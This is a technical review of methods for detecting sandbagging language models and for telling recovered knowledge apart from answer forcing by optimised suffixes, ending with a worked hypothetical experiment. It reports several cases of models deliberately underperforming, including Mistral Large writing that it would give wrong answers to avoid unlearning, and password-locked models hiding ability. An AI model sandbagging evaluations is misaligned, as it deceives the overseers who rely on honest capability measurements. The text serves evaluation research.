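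A rough calculation gives the amount. Suppose the model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions, deliberately gets all of those wrong and guesses on the rest. It scores

$$s = \frac{1-k}{4}$$

so $k = 1 - 4s$. For a score of 6.5%, $k$ is 74%, and the same model would score about 80% if it tried its best. After fine-tuning on a few demonstrations, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 80.4%, and with trained adjustments to the chosen heads it averaged 87.4%.

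The close match is partly luck. A sandbagging model may still give some answers it knows are right, which makes the formula's estimate too low. Mistral-24B scored 16.5% on the same test, which implies an honest score of about 50%, but it reached 90% after the adjustments. The estimate can also be too high, because avoiding the right answer is easier than finding it. A model that can rule out one option per question can always choose that option and score 0%. If it tried its best, it would guess among the other three and score 33%. A score far below chance is therefore strong evidence that a model knows something, but weaker evidence of how much it knows.

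An elicitation method can also reveal knowledge by lowering the score, which someone looking only for improvements would record as a failure. Mistral-24B scored 24.3% on MMLU, which is consistent with guessing. Five worked examples lowered its score to 15.6%, which guessing would almost never produce on 400 questions. Perhaps the examples helped the model recognise the right answers and therefore avoid them.

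A model that only returns to chance, like the one that rises from 7% to 25%, has not shown recovery, because choosing at random would give the same score. Adding noise to the weights raised Llama-3.3-70B from 6.5% to an average of 30.3% on ARC-Challenge, but 18.5 points of that 23.8-point gain only bring the model up to chance. The five trials had a standard deviation of 30 points, which is possible only if at least one of them scored above 50%. The noise probably broke the sandbagging in some trials and did little in others, so the separate scores would be more informative than their mean.

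Noise left the four locked and circuit-broken Mistral models below chance, at between 0% and 15.6%. If they still answered with a letter, the scores of about 15% suggest that they kept both the knowledge and the habit of avoiding right answers. The scores near 0% could mean that the models avoided the right option almost every time, or that the noise left them unable to produce a readable answer, in which case the score is no evidence of knowledge. A count of valid answers would distinguish these cases, but Niyigaba and colleagues report only accuracy.

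Many sandbagging models also don't score below chance. Greenblatt and colleagues trained theirs to imitate a weak model, and a good imitation gets the same score as the weak model. The sandbagging model Cedar imitated Llama-3.1-8B so well that the auditing team found no suspicious answers in its transcripts.

### Adding noise instead of answers

Random noise is an attractive elicitation method because it contains no information about the test. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights and tested the model repeatedly as they made the numbers larger. They expected noise to make an honest model worse, but to disrupt a sandbagging model's underperformance before it destroyed the model's ability.

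In the noise experiments, the improvement ratio was the best score with noise divided by the score without it. Honest models had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models between 1.18 and 10.3. These ranges don't overlap, but a ratio can be large just because the starting score was small. A password-locked Mistral model had a ratio of 3.12 on WMDP. A rise from 20% to 62% would give about that ratio, and so would a rise from 5% to 15.6%, which is well below chance. Either rise would help detect sandbagging, but only the first would show that noise had recovered the ability.

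Problems without answer options avoid this ambiguity, since random disruption won't produce right answers to them. On the mathematics test GSM8K, noise multiplied the score of a password-locked DeepSeek model by five. Nobody had trained or told another model, Mistral Large, to underperform. Its instructions were to do its best, but before each question it read a developer's note warning that a good score in arithmetic would lead to unlearning. It scored 66.6% on 30 problems, and sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would give a wrong answer to stay below the threshold. Two versions with added noise solved all 30 problems and did not mention the note.

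The noise was generated without using the answers, but the researchers picked the best result by its score. A full sweep like the one they describe, with 101 noise levels and five sets of random numbers, produces about 500 noised models. If each still had a two-in-three chance on every problem, the best of them would get about 27 of the 30 right by luck. The chance that even one got all 30 would be only about 0.3%, so luck is a poor explanation for two perfect scores. The model's written reasons for answering wrongly are separate evidence that doesn't depend on the noise.

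A small change to the prompt had the same effect. When Tice and colleagues deleted a phrase saying that the answers were being monitored, Mistral Large returned to full performance. The deletion could not have given the model the answers, so this too was elicitation.

Noise was less useful on Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models. It improved scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models sandbagged and 4% on tasks where they performed well. The difference was statistically significant, but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably.

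### What this implies for an optimised suffix

No published test appears to use an optimised universal suffix to raise the scores of password-locked or circuit-broken models. The closest work, *ContextBench* (2025), looks for the opposite effect. It built models that sandbag when the prompt contains a password, then searched for the password by making wrong answers more probable. Greedy coordinate gradient search found a one-token password in 2.5% of cases, and a related method, EPO, found it in 5.1%.

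Another model's trigger was any text suggesting that an evaluation was under way. EPO failed to find such text when it optimised for the model's output. When the researchers instead optimised for a direction in the activations that signalled the trigger, the resulting inputs caused sandbagging in nearly 100% of cases. They found that direction using examples of the trigger, which an outside evaluator would not have. Still, the result suggests that the choice of optimisation target may matter more than the search algorithm, as it did for the prefixes that restored unlearned models.

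In a password-locked model, the password is a short universal string that restores the full score, and it contains no answers if the researchers chose it properly. A search for such a string need not find the password itself, since prefilling and worked examples also unlocked some models. But if the model was trained to ignore wrong passwords, the search may get little indication that it is getting closer.

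A suffix search that uses the right answers might find a shortcut before it finds a way to unlock the hidden ability. Suppose a locked model scores 30% without its password, 60% with it, and 55% with an optimised suffix. The suffix has closed five-sixths of the gap, but if it also lifts a control model that lacks the knowledge from 30% to 50%, most of the gain has another explanation. The password result shows that the locked model could have answered from knowledge, but not that it did so with the suffix.

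A failed suffix would be just as hard to interpret, because the result depends on both the strength of the lock and the search. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are poorly suited to testing prompt-based methods, since they did not specifically try to make the locks resist such methods. A suffix that unlocks one of these models might not work on Cedar, which resisted the auditing team's prompts.

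### Built models and models that sandbag unprompted

A model that sandbags on its own initiative has no password, so there may be no short string that restores its full performance, and the evaluator has no known score to compare with. The internal mechanism may also differ. A locked model can follow a simple rule, underperforming whenever the password is absent, while a model that sandbags on its own initiative may base its decision on many features of the situation.

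Locked models are probably easier to unlock in one respect, because their training includes many examples of the good performance they hide. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether training history matters, using very small models that applied simple functions to digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

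A capable model might also resist elicitation. Roger and Greenblatt note that a scheming model, one that pursues hidden goals, could influence what it learns from further training, so that its gains on the training questions do not carry over to the questions it fails on purpose. It might also recognise an optimised suffix as a sign that it is being tested. Locked models do neither unless their builders train them to.

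Other differences could make real sandbagging easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues directly trained their models to underperform, so the models never had to work out when or how to do so. A model without such training may have to reason about this in writing, as Mistral Large did, and an evaluator can read that reasoning without first raising the score.

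## Which checks on the questions and the prompt expose answer forcing?

Once a suffix raises a score, the next step is to change the questions or the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter to a model that knows the answers. If the gain disappears, answer forcing is more likely. Several checks are necessary because the suffix might push the model towards one letter, contain a clue, or make the model pick the longest option, and a change that exposes one of these can miss the others.

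### Moving the right answer

A suffix that pushes the model towards one letter helps only on questions where that letter is right, so the easiest check is to report accuracy separately for the questions with answer A, B, C and D. If the model chooses each letter $i$ with a fixed probability $q_i$ whatever the question, its accuracy on the questions with answer $i$ is $q_i$. The four accuracies then add up to 100%, so their average is 25% however strong the push. For example, if 40% of the answers on a test are A and the suffix makes the model always answer A, the model scores 40% overall, but the average of the four accuracies is still 25%. This average is useful when an evaluator can't make the four answers equally common.

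A stricter version puts the right answer at the same letter on every question, then repeats the test with the next letter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with MMLU in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and measured the gap between each model's best and worst letter. When the models answered directly, the gap was 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. Adding five worked examples to the prompt widened the gap to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B and from 1.6 to 10.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Text around the question can create a preference for a letter, so an evaluator has to measure the gap with the suffix in place.

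Written reasoning usually narrows the gap. Asking DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced it to 1.5 points, and models trained to reason at length showed almost no preference. Option-probability scoring normally doesn't let the model reason first, so it is more prone to this problem. Results in English may not hold in other languages, since GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with step-by-step reasoning.

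Moving the right answer can't show whether a model prefers the letter A or whichever option comes first, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. This hardly matters for detecting answer forcing, because neither preference depends on what the options say.

An evaluator can also cancel the preference by averaging over several orders of the options. Suppose the model gives option $i$ in position $j$ the score $u_i + b_j + c_j$, where $u_i$ depends on the content, $b_j$ is the model's own preference for the position and $c_j$ is the suffix's push. If every option appears once in each of the four positions, its average score is

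$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}(u_i + b_j + c_j) = u_i + \bar b + \bar c$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so the winning option depends only on the content. Scores in real models aren't exactly additive, but the averaging should still remove most of the push.

The evaluator has to average the scores separately with and without the suffix. If a model scores 30% on plain questions and 54% with the suffix, but 52% and 54% after averaging, then nearly all of the suffix's effect was on label preferences. The model may still know a great deal, since its averaged score without the suffix was 52%.

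*Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 41 models on 12 benchmarks that separates two quantities an evaluator can measure. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The *skew* is how unevenly the model uses the letters on those questions. If every option appears equally often in every position, the overall unevenness is exactly the product of the two. The flip rate tracked accuracy and uncertainty, and the skew tracked the estimated label prior. A suffix that lowers only the skew has therefore probably changed the label prior, while one that lowers the flip rate has made the model more consistent about content.

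More consistent choices need not come from knowledge, since no permutation will expose a suffix that makes the model pick the longest option.

### A null prompt that includes the suffix

Another way to measure the label prior is to ask the model for an answer without giving it a question. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a prompt with one negative and one positive film review as examples, followed by "N/A" in place of the next review. An unbiased model would have split its probability evenly, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

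Their correction, *contextual calibration*, divides each label's probability by its probability under the content-free input. In this example, the corrected prediction is "Positive" only if the model gives that label more than 61.8% on a real review. The correction raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points. It does not use the right answers, so these gains are a good example of how a label prior can hide ability.

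Zhao and colleagues replaced only the test input, because the bias depended on the rest of the prompt. GPT-3 was biased towards labels that were frequent in the examples, appeared near the end of the prompt or were common words in its training data. In one setup, when the last example was negative, it answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time, although three-quarters of the examples were positive. Suffixes also come near the end of the prompt, so they could bias answers in a similar way.

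Soor and colleagues built a similar correction into the loss of their suffix search. With $x$ for the question, $d$ for the suffix and $a$ for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is:", their calibrated loss for a label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cal}} = -\log p(y \mid x, d, a) \;-\; \big[-\log p(y \mid a)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss with the question and the suffix, and the second is the loss on a null prompt, which contains only the fixed phrase. The full version also combines different spellings of a label, such as "yes" and "Yes."

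This null prompt leaves out the suffix, so the correction can't remove a bias that the suffix itself introduces. With one spelling per label, the second term doesn't depend on the suffix, so the search ranks suffixes exactly as it would without calibration. With several spellings, the null prompt affects how much weight each spelling gets, but the correction still doesn't penalise a suffix for making one label more probable on every question.

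The remedy is to keep the suffix in the null prompt and blank out only the question:

$$\log p(y \mid x, d, a) - \log p(y \mid \varnothing, d, a)$$

Suppose a model correctly leans towards "yes" by 1 unit on one question and towards "no" by 1 unit on another, and the suffix adds 2 units to "yes" on both. With neither a question nor a suffix, the model leans towards neither answer. In the table, a positive number means the model answers "yes".

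| | Right answer "yes" | Right answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the suffix | +1 | −1 |
| With the suffix | +3 | +1 |
| Corrected by a null prompt without the suffix | +3 | +1 |
| Corrected by a null prompt with the suffix | +1 | −1 |

Only the last correction removes the push and makes both answers correct. If the model had no information about the answers, the same correction would leave the options equally likely, and a score that came from the push would fall to chance.

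The calibrated log-likelihood of the right label may reveal little about a drop in accuracy. In experiments by Soor and colleagues, suffixes cut Phi-1.5's accuracy at comparing sentences by 45.3 points, but the average calibrated log-likelihood changed by only about 0.2, from 4.2. It covers only the right label, whereas accuracy depends on which label has the higher probability.

Blank questions can introduce a bias of their own. In *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023), one task was to decide whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in place of both, the model leaned towards "yes", apparently because the two texts matched. Zhou and colleagues instead averaged each label's probability over a batch of real questions and corrected for this average. Like the blank-question method, this requires no right answers. If an evaluator keeps the suffix in every prompt, the average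 includes any shift the suffix causes towards a label. But the test should have balanced labels, since otherwise the correction also removes a preference that the right answers justify.

Another option is to use several blank inputs. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three, and *SCOPE* (2025) uses many meaningless prompts to estimate which positions a model prefers. Null prompts remove the content of the options, so they cannot detect a preference that depends on it.

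### Looking for answers in the string

The simplest protection against leakage is a token ban. Soor and colleagues gave label words, non-English characters and control symbols a score of minus infinity, so the search could never choose them. Such a ban can still miss other words that force an answer. In the BERT prompts, "consecrated" produced "bishop" every time.

Zhong and colleagues found that case by checking how often each prompt produced the most common answer. An evaluator can do the same for every answer on a test. If a suffix contains "Brazil" and most of the newly right answers are "Brazil", the suffix probably leaked a clue. Deleting its tokens one at a time shows which token the gain depends on.

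Putting fixed text between the suffix and the answer also helps. Soor and colleagues placed their suffix before "The answer is:", so its last token did not lead straight into the label, unlike "electric", which led straight into "piano". The suffix can still affect the label through attention.

An evaluator can look for clues that a reader would miss by giving several other models the answer options without the question, and comparing their scores with and without the suffix. Higher scores with the suffix suggest that it contains information about the answers or encourages a shortcut. If the scores don't change, the suffix could still contain a clue that only the model under test associates with an answer.

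The most thorough protection is a loss that contains no answers, such as one that rewards only the opening "The answer is". Even if the evaluator picks the best of 50 suffixes by their scores, that choice conveys at most $\log_2 50 \approx 5.6$ bits, compared with about 299 bits for a free choice of 20 tokens. A suffix trained with this loss can still activate a test-taking shortcut.

### Searching with a shuffled answer key

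An evaluator can find out how much of a training score could come from memorised answers by rerunning the search with an answer key unrelated to the questions. The idea comes from research on *probes*, small classifiers that researchers train on a model's internal activity to find out what information it contains. A probe may identify nouns and verbs because the activity contains grammatical information, or because the probe has memorised which words are nouns.

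Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training the same kind of probe on the random labels. A probe can learn this *control task* only by memorising words. They defined *selectivity* as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

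A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more flexible probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the flexible probe could have got most of its score by memorising.

To test a suffix, the evaluator shuffles the answers among the training questions, keeping the number of A, B, C and D answers the same, and then searches for a second suffix using the shuffled key. The second search should use the same suffix length, loss and amount of computation as the first. If the training score is 54% with the real key and 33% with the shuffled key, the selectivity is the difference, 21 points. If the search memorises both keys equally well, memorising arbitrary answers can explain about eight of the points above the 25% expected by chance.

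A suffix fitted to a random key should score about 25% against another random key on held-out questions, because a random key has no pattern that carries over to new questions. The shuffled-key check therefore adds little to a good held-out test. It is most useful when questions are scarce or when someone has published only a training score.

High selectivity does not rule out shortcuts. Shuffling the answer key breaks the link between the questions and the right answers, but it also breaks the link between the right answers and the longest options. A suffix that makes the model pick the longest option therefore scores well on the real key and badly on the shuffled one, just as a suffix that elicits knowledge would.

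The solution is to keep the suspected shortcut in the control key. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar for probes that predict whether a piece of a model's internal activity will help it answer. Success was more common at some positions in the model's reasoning than at others, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among examples from the same position. The probes still separated successes from failures better than their controls did, so they had learned more than position.

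On a test where the longest option is right 46% of the time, an evaluator could make a control key that marks the longest option as right on a random 46% of questions and a random other option on the rest. A suffix that makes the model choose the longest option would score 46% on this key, even on new questions. A model that gave the true answer every time would match the key on only about 31% of questions, so knowledge hardly helps. If the score on held-out questions is 54% with the real key and 46% with the control key, choosing the longest option could explain all but eight points of the real score.

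A random key differs from one that is *systematically wrong*. If a suffix can force wrong answers as easily as right ones on the training questions, it is reasonable to suspect that the answers don't depend on knowledge, because the search could have memorised either key. On held-out questions that suspicion is mistaken, because a score far below chance requires information about the right option, as it did for the sandbagging models. Likewise, a model can reliably choose the letter *after* the right one only if it can first identify the right one.

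This information may again come from a shortcut. If the longest option is right 46% of the time, a model that avoids it and guesses among the other three scores $(100 - 46)/3 = 18\%$. A suffix could therefore lower the held-out score from 25% to 18% without the model using any knowledge of the subject, but a score of 5% would be hard to explain this way.

Researchers disagree about what control tasks measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels create an unnatural task. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. A random answer key is equally unnatural, and it may be harder for the suffix search to fit than a real key for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge.

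*Probing via Prompting* found a more serious difficulty with the control task when it applied the task to GPT-2 with an adjustable prefix. The prefix scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 19.8 points, the lowest of the methods compared, while a linear probe's was 40.8. But on a GPT-2 with random weights, the prefix scored only 7.7% on the random labels, while the linear probe still scored 35.8%. So the trained model had helped the prefix memorise the labels, presumably by making individual words easier to recognise.

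A high score on a shuffled key therefore doesn't measure only what the suffix can store. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell which explanation is right. It makes sense to interpret low selectivity the same way for suffixes.

### Random strings of the same length

The rows of punctuation that Shi and colleagues tested show that a string with no content can raise a score, and that its length and position matter. A fair comparison therefore uses random strings of the same length in tokens and in the same position as the optimised suffix.

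Attack research has a standard version of this baseline. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), each attempt replaces all ten suffix tokens with random ones, and the attack stops when the model gives a wrong answer. A random attempt uses much less computation than a round of greedy coordinate gradient search, so the random attack gets many more attempts. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses the same baseline.

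An evaluator measuring ability should draw the random strings in advance and use each one on every held-out question, rather than retrying until the answer is right. The average score then shows the effect of adding arbitrary text. To measure how much selection alone contributes, the evaluator can also pick the random string that does best on the training questions and test it on the held-out ones.

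If random strings raise the score as much as the optimised suffix does, the gain does not depend on the optimisation. This is evidence against leakage but not against elicitation. A random string contains no answers, so if it raises the score well above chance, the extra correct answers must come from the model or the test.

If the optimised suffix works and random strings don't, the gain depends on the suffix's particular tokens. Those tokens may have elicited knowledge, carried a clue or activated a shortcut, but this comparison can't show which.

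### Hiding or changing the question

Shortcuts based on the options should still work when the question is missing, so an evaluator can remove the questions and measure the score with and without the suffix. If the suffix adds 24 points on the full test and 20 points on the options alone, most of the gain may not depend on the questions.

The suffix may not be the best one for answering from the options alone, so a stricter check is to search for a separate suffix with the questions hidden and test it on held-out options. This is similar to Chandak and colleagues' experiment, which trained a model on the options, but here only the suffix can change.

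A model that scores well without seeing the question may be inferring it from the options rather than cheating. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* tested 12 models on three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance from the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science questions. When models tried to infer the missing science question, they got it right in 83% of the cases where their answer was correct, but in only 9% of the cases where it was wrong.

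*BenchMarker* turns this into a check. Models answer from the options alone and then guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess means the same as the real question. If the meanings differ, a right answer is more likely to have come from a shortcut.

Changing an option can confirm a suspected shortcut. One question in *Test-Time Reasoners* asked which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle instead.

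Subtracting the options-only gain from the full gain gives only a rough estimate of knowledge. The subtraction removes too much if the model can also answer the guessable questions from knowledge. It removes too little if the shortcut depends on the question's text, as when a model picks the option that shares the most words with the question.

Rewording the questions tests whether the suffix depends on their exact phrasing. If accuracy falls from 54% to 35% after an evaluator rewrites each question without changing its meaning, the suffix probably depended on the original wording. A stable score is less informative because the answer options, and any shortcuts in them, have stayed the same.

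A more demanding version changes the question so that a different option becomes right. With the options Mercury, Mars, Venus and Jupiter, an evaluator can ask first for the largest of these planets and then the smallest. A model that consistently chooses by letter, length or style gives the same answer both times, so it scores zero if only pairs with two right answers count. A model that guesses at random gets both right one time in 16. Writing such pairs takes work and subject expertise, and a poorly written pair may contain a new clue.

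### Removing the options

If the model has to write its own answer, it can't use the options. Chandak and colleagues recommend this format, with another model comparing each written answer to a reference answer. Guessing rarely succeeds on such questions, so if a suffix found on multiple-choice questions also raises the free-form score, that is much stronger evidence of knowledge. The suffix could still leak answers, because a clue in it can help with a written answer too.

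A failure to transfer is weaker evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. The suffix may have made the model produce an answer letter, which is useless without options, or it may have restored the ranking of the options without restoring readable text, as some prefixes did for unlearned models. The grading model can also make mistakes. Some questions, such as those asking which of several statements is false, make no sense without their options.

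Even when the prompt includes the options, a written answer can be more reliable than one based on the first letter's probability. *Bits or permutations?* cites a comparison in which, where the two methods disagreed, the written answers changed less when the options were reordered.

The evaluator can also build new tasks from the same facts. A model that can pick Canberra as Australia's capital should be able to correct a text that names Sydney, or work out which country a visitor to Canberra is in. If a suffix found on multiple-choice questions also helps with these tasks, its effect probably does not come from a shortcut specific to multiple choice. Failure on a new task can mean only that the task requires an additional skill. The evaluator should also try the suffix on an unrelated subject, because a similar gain there would suggest that the suffix mostly improves general performance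 or test-taking.

### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

If a model writes out its reasoning, an evaluator can check whether the reasoning leads to the answer. This check requires a run in which the model writes its answers.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, developed a way to do this for models under pressure from a user. A model first answered a question and then faced eight objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a suggested wrong answer. After each reply, a second model read only the reasoning, without the question or the right answer, and reported which option it had reached. Applied to an optimised suffix, the same comparison gives four cases:

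| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning reaches the right option | Consistent with elicitation | Something overrode the reasoning |
| Reasoning reaches a wrong option | Possible answer forcing | No sign of recovered knowledge |

Li, Krishnan and Padman focused mainly on correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer. They took questions that Qwen3-32B had first answered correctly and examined the point where its answer first became wrong. On two multiple-choice tests, the reasoning still reached the right option in about half of these cases. In one case, the model concluded that the answer was C but then gave D. With its separate reasoning turned off, the share fell to 13–15%.

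GPT-4o checked the second model's reading of 100 examples with right reasoning and a wrong answer. It agreed on 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one. The main weakness is that only Qwen3-32B changed its answer often enough for precise estimates. The pressure also came from a user rather than an optimised string, so we don't know how often a suffix would have the same effect.

The score also depends on where an evaluator reads the answer. In 84% of the cases with right reasoning but a wrong written answer, the right letter was the most probable one just after the reasoning. Scoring option probabilities at that point would have marked those cases right.

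For answer forcing, the important case is wrong reasoning followed by a right answer. If a suffix adds 240 right answers and the reasoning supports only 60 of them, the other 180 need another explanation. The model may still have known those answers, because its written reasoning can point away from an answer it knows. *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness* (Chaudhary, 2026) used one model to write prompts that persuaded others to underperform deliberately. On 78% of the MMLU questions that GPT-4o-mini could normally answer, it wrote that it would underperform but still gave the right answer. In one example, it said it would choose B and then submitted A, which was correct.

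Chaudhary also tested whether the reasoning affected the answer. For 2,419 questions on which the prompts had made a model fail, replacing its reasoning with reasoning from an ordinary run restored the right answer in more than 99% of cases. This shows that the final answer can depend on the text before it, but it is weak evidence about what the model knows, because the replacement reasoning usually contained the right answer and the model could have copied it without knowing it.

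The reverse replacement is more useful for testing a suffix. An evaluator can keep the suffix, insert reasoning that ends at a wrong option, and see whether the model still gives the right letter. If it does, the letter doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Either the suffix forced the letter or the model reached it without writing out the steps.

Agreement between reasoning and answer does not prove elicitation, because the suffix is in the prompt while the model reasons and can influence both. The model may write a plausible justification for an option that the suffix has already made more probable. *Test-Time Reasoners* treats written reasoning as soft evidence even though it passed three checks, none of which involved an optimised suffix. The models usually kept the same answer when they reasoned, another model could predict the answer from the reasoning more than 90% of the time,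 and the reasoning mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the options.

The content of a model's reasoning can be better evidence than its final answer. If a model supports its choice with correct and specific facts that appear nowhere in the question, the options or the suffix, it probably learned those facts in training. Reasoning that only says one option sounds more precise than the others is evidence of a shortcut, even when the answer is right.

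## How would a full experiment be set up, and how would its result be read?

The following experiment and all its scores are invented. An evaluator wants to know whether an optimised suffix can bring out hidden knowledge in a model, and how much of the increase in score comes from that knowledge. The model under test is password-locked, so the evaluator can use the password to measure the hidden knowledge. A control model has the same architecture and size but no training data on the subject of the test.

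The test has 1,000 four-option questions, and each letter is right on 250 of them. The evaluator uses option-probability scoring and divides the questions into three sets, each with balanced letters:

- 300 questions for optimising, which the search uses together with their answers.
- 200 questions for choosing among the 50 suffixes that separate runs of the search produce.
- 500 held-out questions, which nobody touches until only one suffix is left.

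The evaluator puts questions about the same fact in the same set, since a suffix could otherwise carry a clue from one set to another. The evaluator also checks that the password lock works. In their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues accepted a model as sandbagging only if the password raised its score by at least ten percentage points and the difference was statistically significant on 100 samples.

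### Choosing among suffixes

The score on the 300 optimisation questions is almost worthless as evidence, because a 20-token suffix could in principle encode enough of the answer key to reach 81%. The 200 selection questions are safer, since the search never used their answers, but choosing the best of many suffixes also inflates a score. If $K$ useless suffixes each have a true score of $p$, the best of them on $n$ questions will appear to score about

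$$p + \kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. With $p = 0.25$ and $n = 200$, the square root is 3.1 percentage points, so the best of 50 useless suffixes looks like 32%. On new questions it would fall back to 25% on average. The formula assumes that the suffixes lead to unrelated guesses, and the inflation is smaller if many of them produce the same answers.

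Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that it arises whenever a researcher picks a prompt and reports its performance on the same data, even if the model learns nothing from those data. A suffix search has this problem and can also memorise answers, so the two steps get separate questions.

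The inflation can be large. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in that set, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. These loops reused the same questions for many rounds, so a single choice among 50 suffixes should inflate the score less. A larger selection set made the scores more accurate. It also increased held-out gains on a question-sorting task, but not on school mathematics.

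If some suffixes really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real fraction is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$, where $s$ is the spread of the true scores and $e$ is the spread of the measurement errors that differ between suffixes. If $s$ is 3 points and $e$ is 3.1, the best of 50 suffixes will appear to beat the average one by about 9.6 points, and slightly less than half of that lead is real.

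Hu and Tang found that testing on a small set of 64 untouched questions removed the bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. The hypothetical experiment therefore keeps half of its questions for the final test.

### The held-out scores

| Prompt | Locked model | Ignorant control model |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 27% | 26% |
| Random suffixes of the same length (average) | 28% | not tested |
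| Suffix optimised on the locked model | 51% | 27% |
| Suffix optimised on the control model | not tested | 31% |
| Password | 62% | not tested |

The chosen suffix had scored 55% on the 200 selection questions. A four-point drop is unsurprising, given the winner's curse and chance.

The raw gain is 51 − 27 = 24 points. The control model gained 5 points from a suffix of its own, although it had no hidden knowledge to reveal. With $P$ for the plain score and $S$ for the score with a suffix, the net gain subtracts the control model's gain from that of the locked model:

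$$(S_{\text{locked}} - P_{\text{locked}}) - (S_{\text{control}} - P_{\text{control}}) = 24 - 5 = 19$$

The password raises the locked model's score from 27 to 62, so the model was hiding 35 points. The suffix recovered 24 of those points, or 69%, counting gains from any source. Subtracting the control model's 5-point gain leaves 19 points, or 54%, as an estimate of the share recovered through knowledge.

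Random suffixes added only one point, so extra text alone explains very little. The evaluator shouldn't subtract that point as well, because the control model's 5-point gain already includes any effect of adding text.

The subtraction assumes that shortcuts that need no knowledge helped both models equally. They may have helped the locked model less, since a shortcut can't add a point on a question the model now answers from knowledge. The control model's suffix corrected about 5 in every 74 wrong answers. If shortcuts corrected the same fraction of the locked model's remaining errors, knowledge alone would have brought the locked model to 47.4%, a gain of about 20 points instead of 19. But the locked model may also be easier to steer with a prompt than the control model, in which case 19 is too high.

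### How precise is the net gain?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is then $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the four scores in the net gain it is between 2.0 and 2.2 percentage points. If the four scores are independent, the standard error of the net gain is

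$$\sqrt{2.24^2 + 1.99^2 + 2.07^2 + 1.96^2} \approx 4.1$$

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±8 points. The net gain is therefore somewhere between 11 and 27 points. The share of the gap is even less certain, because the gap is also an estimate. A similar calculation puts the net share between roughly 32% and 76%. The evaluator can conclude that the suffix did something for the locked model that it didn't do for the control model, but can't say whether it recovered most of the hidden ability.

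Both models answered the same 500 questions, so the four scores are not independent and the evaluator can use a paired analysis. For each question, the evaluator takes the change in the locked model's mark (1, 0 or −1) and subtracts the change in the control model's mark. The average of these differences is still 19 points, but the standard error now comes from how much they vary. A question that a model gets right both with and without the suffix contributes no change, so differences in difficulty between questions largely cancel out.

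Suppose the suffix made 150 of the locked model's answers newly right and 30 newly wrong, and the control model's own suffix made 60 newly right and 35 newly wrong. If the changes in the two models are unrelated, pairing each question's results with and without the suffix narrows the interval for the net gain from ±8.1 to ±6.1 points. Getting the same precision without pairing would take about 870 held-out questions. The control model's own gain is 5 ± 5.6 points if the scores are treated as independent, so it could be zero, but pairing narrows the interval to ±3.8 points, which excludes zero.

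*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that two models scoring around 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing, and by 8 points with it. If the evaluator also averages over many answers to each problem, 2 to 4 points are enough. This averaging matters when models write out answers, which vary from one attempt to the next, but not for option-probability scoring, which has no such variation.

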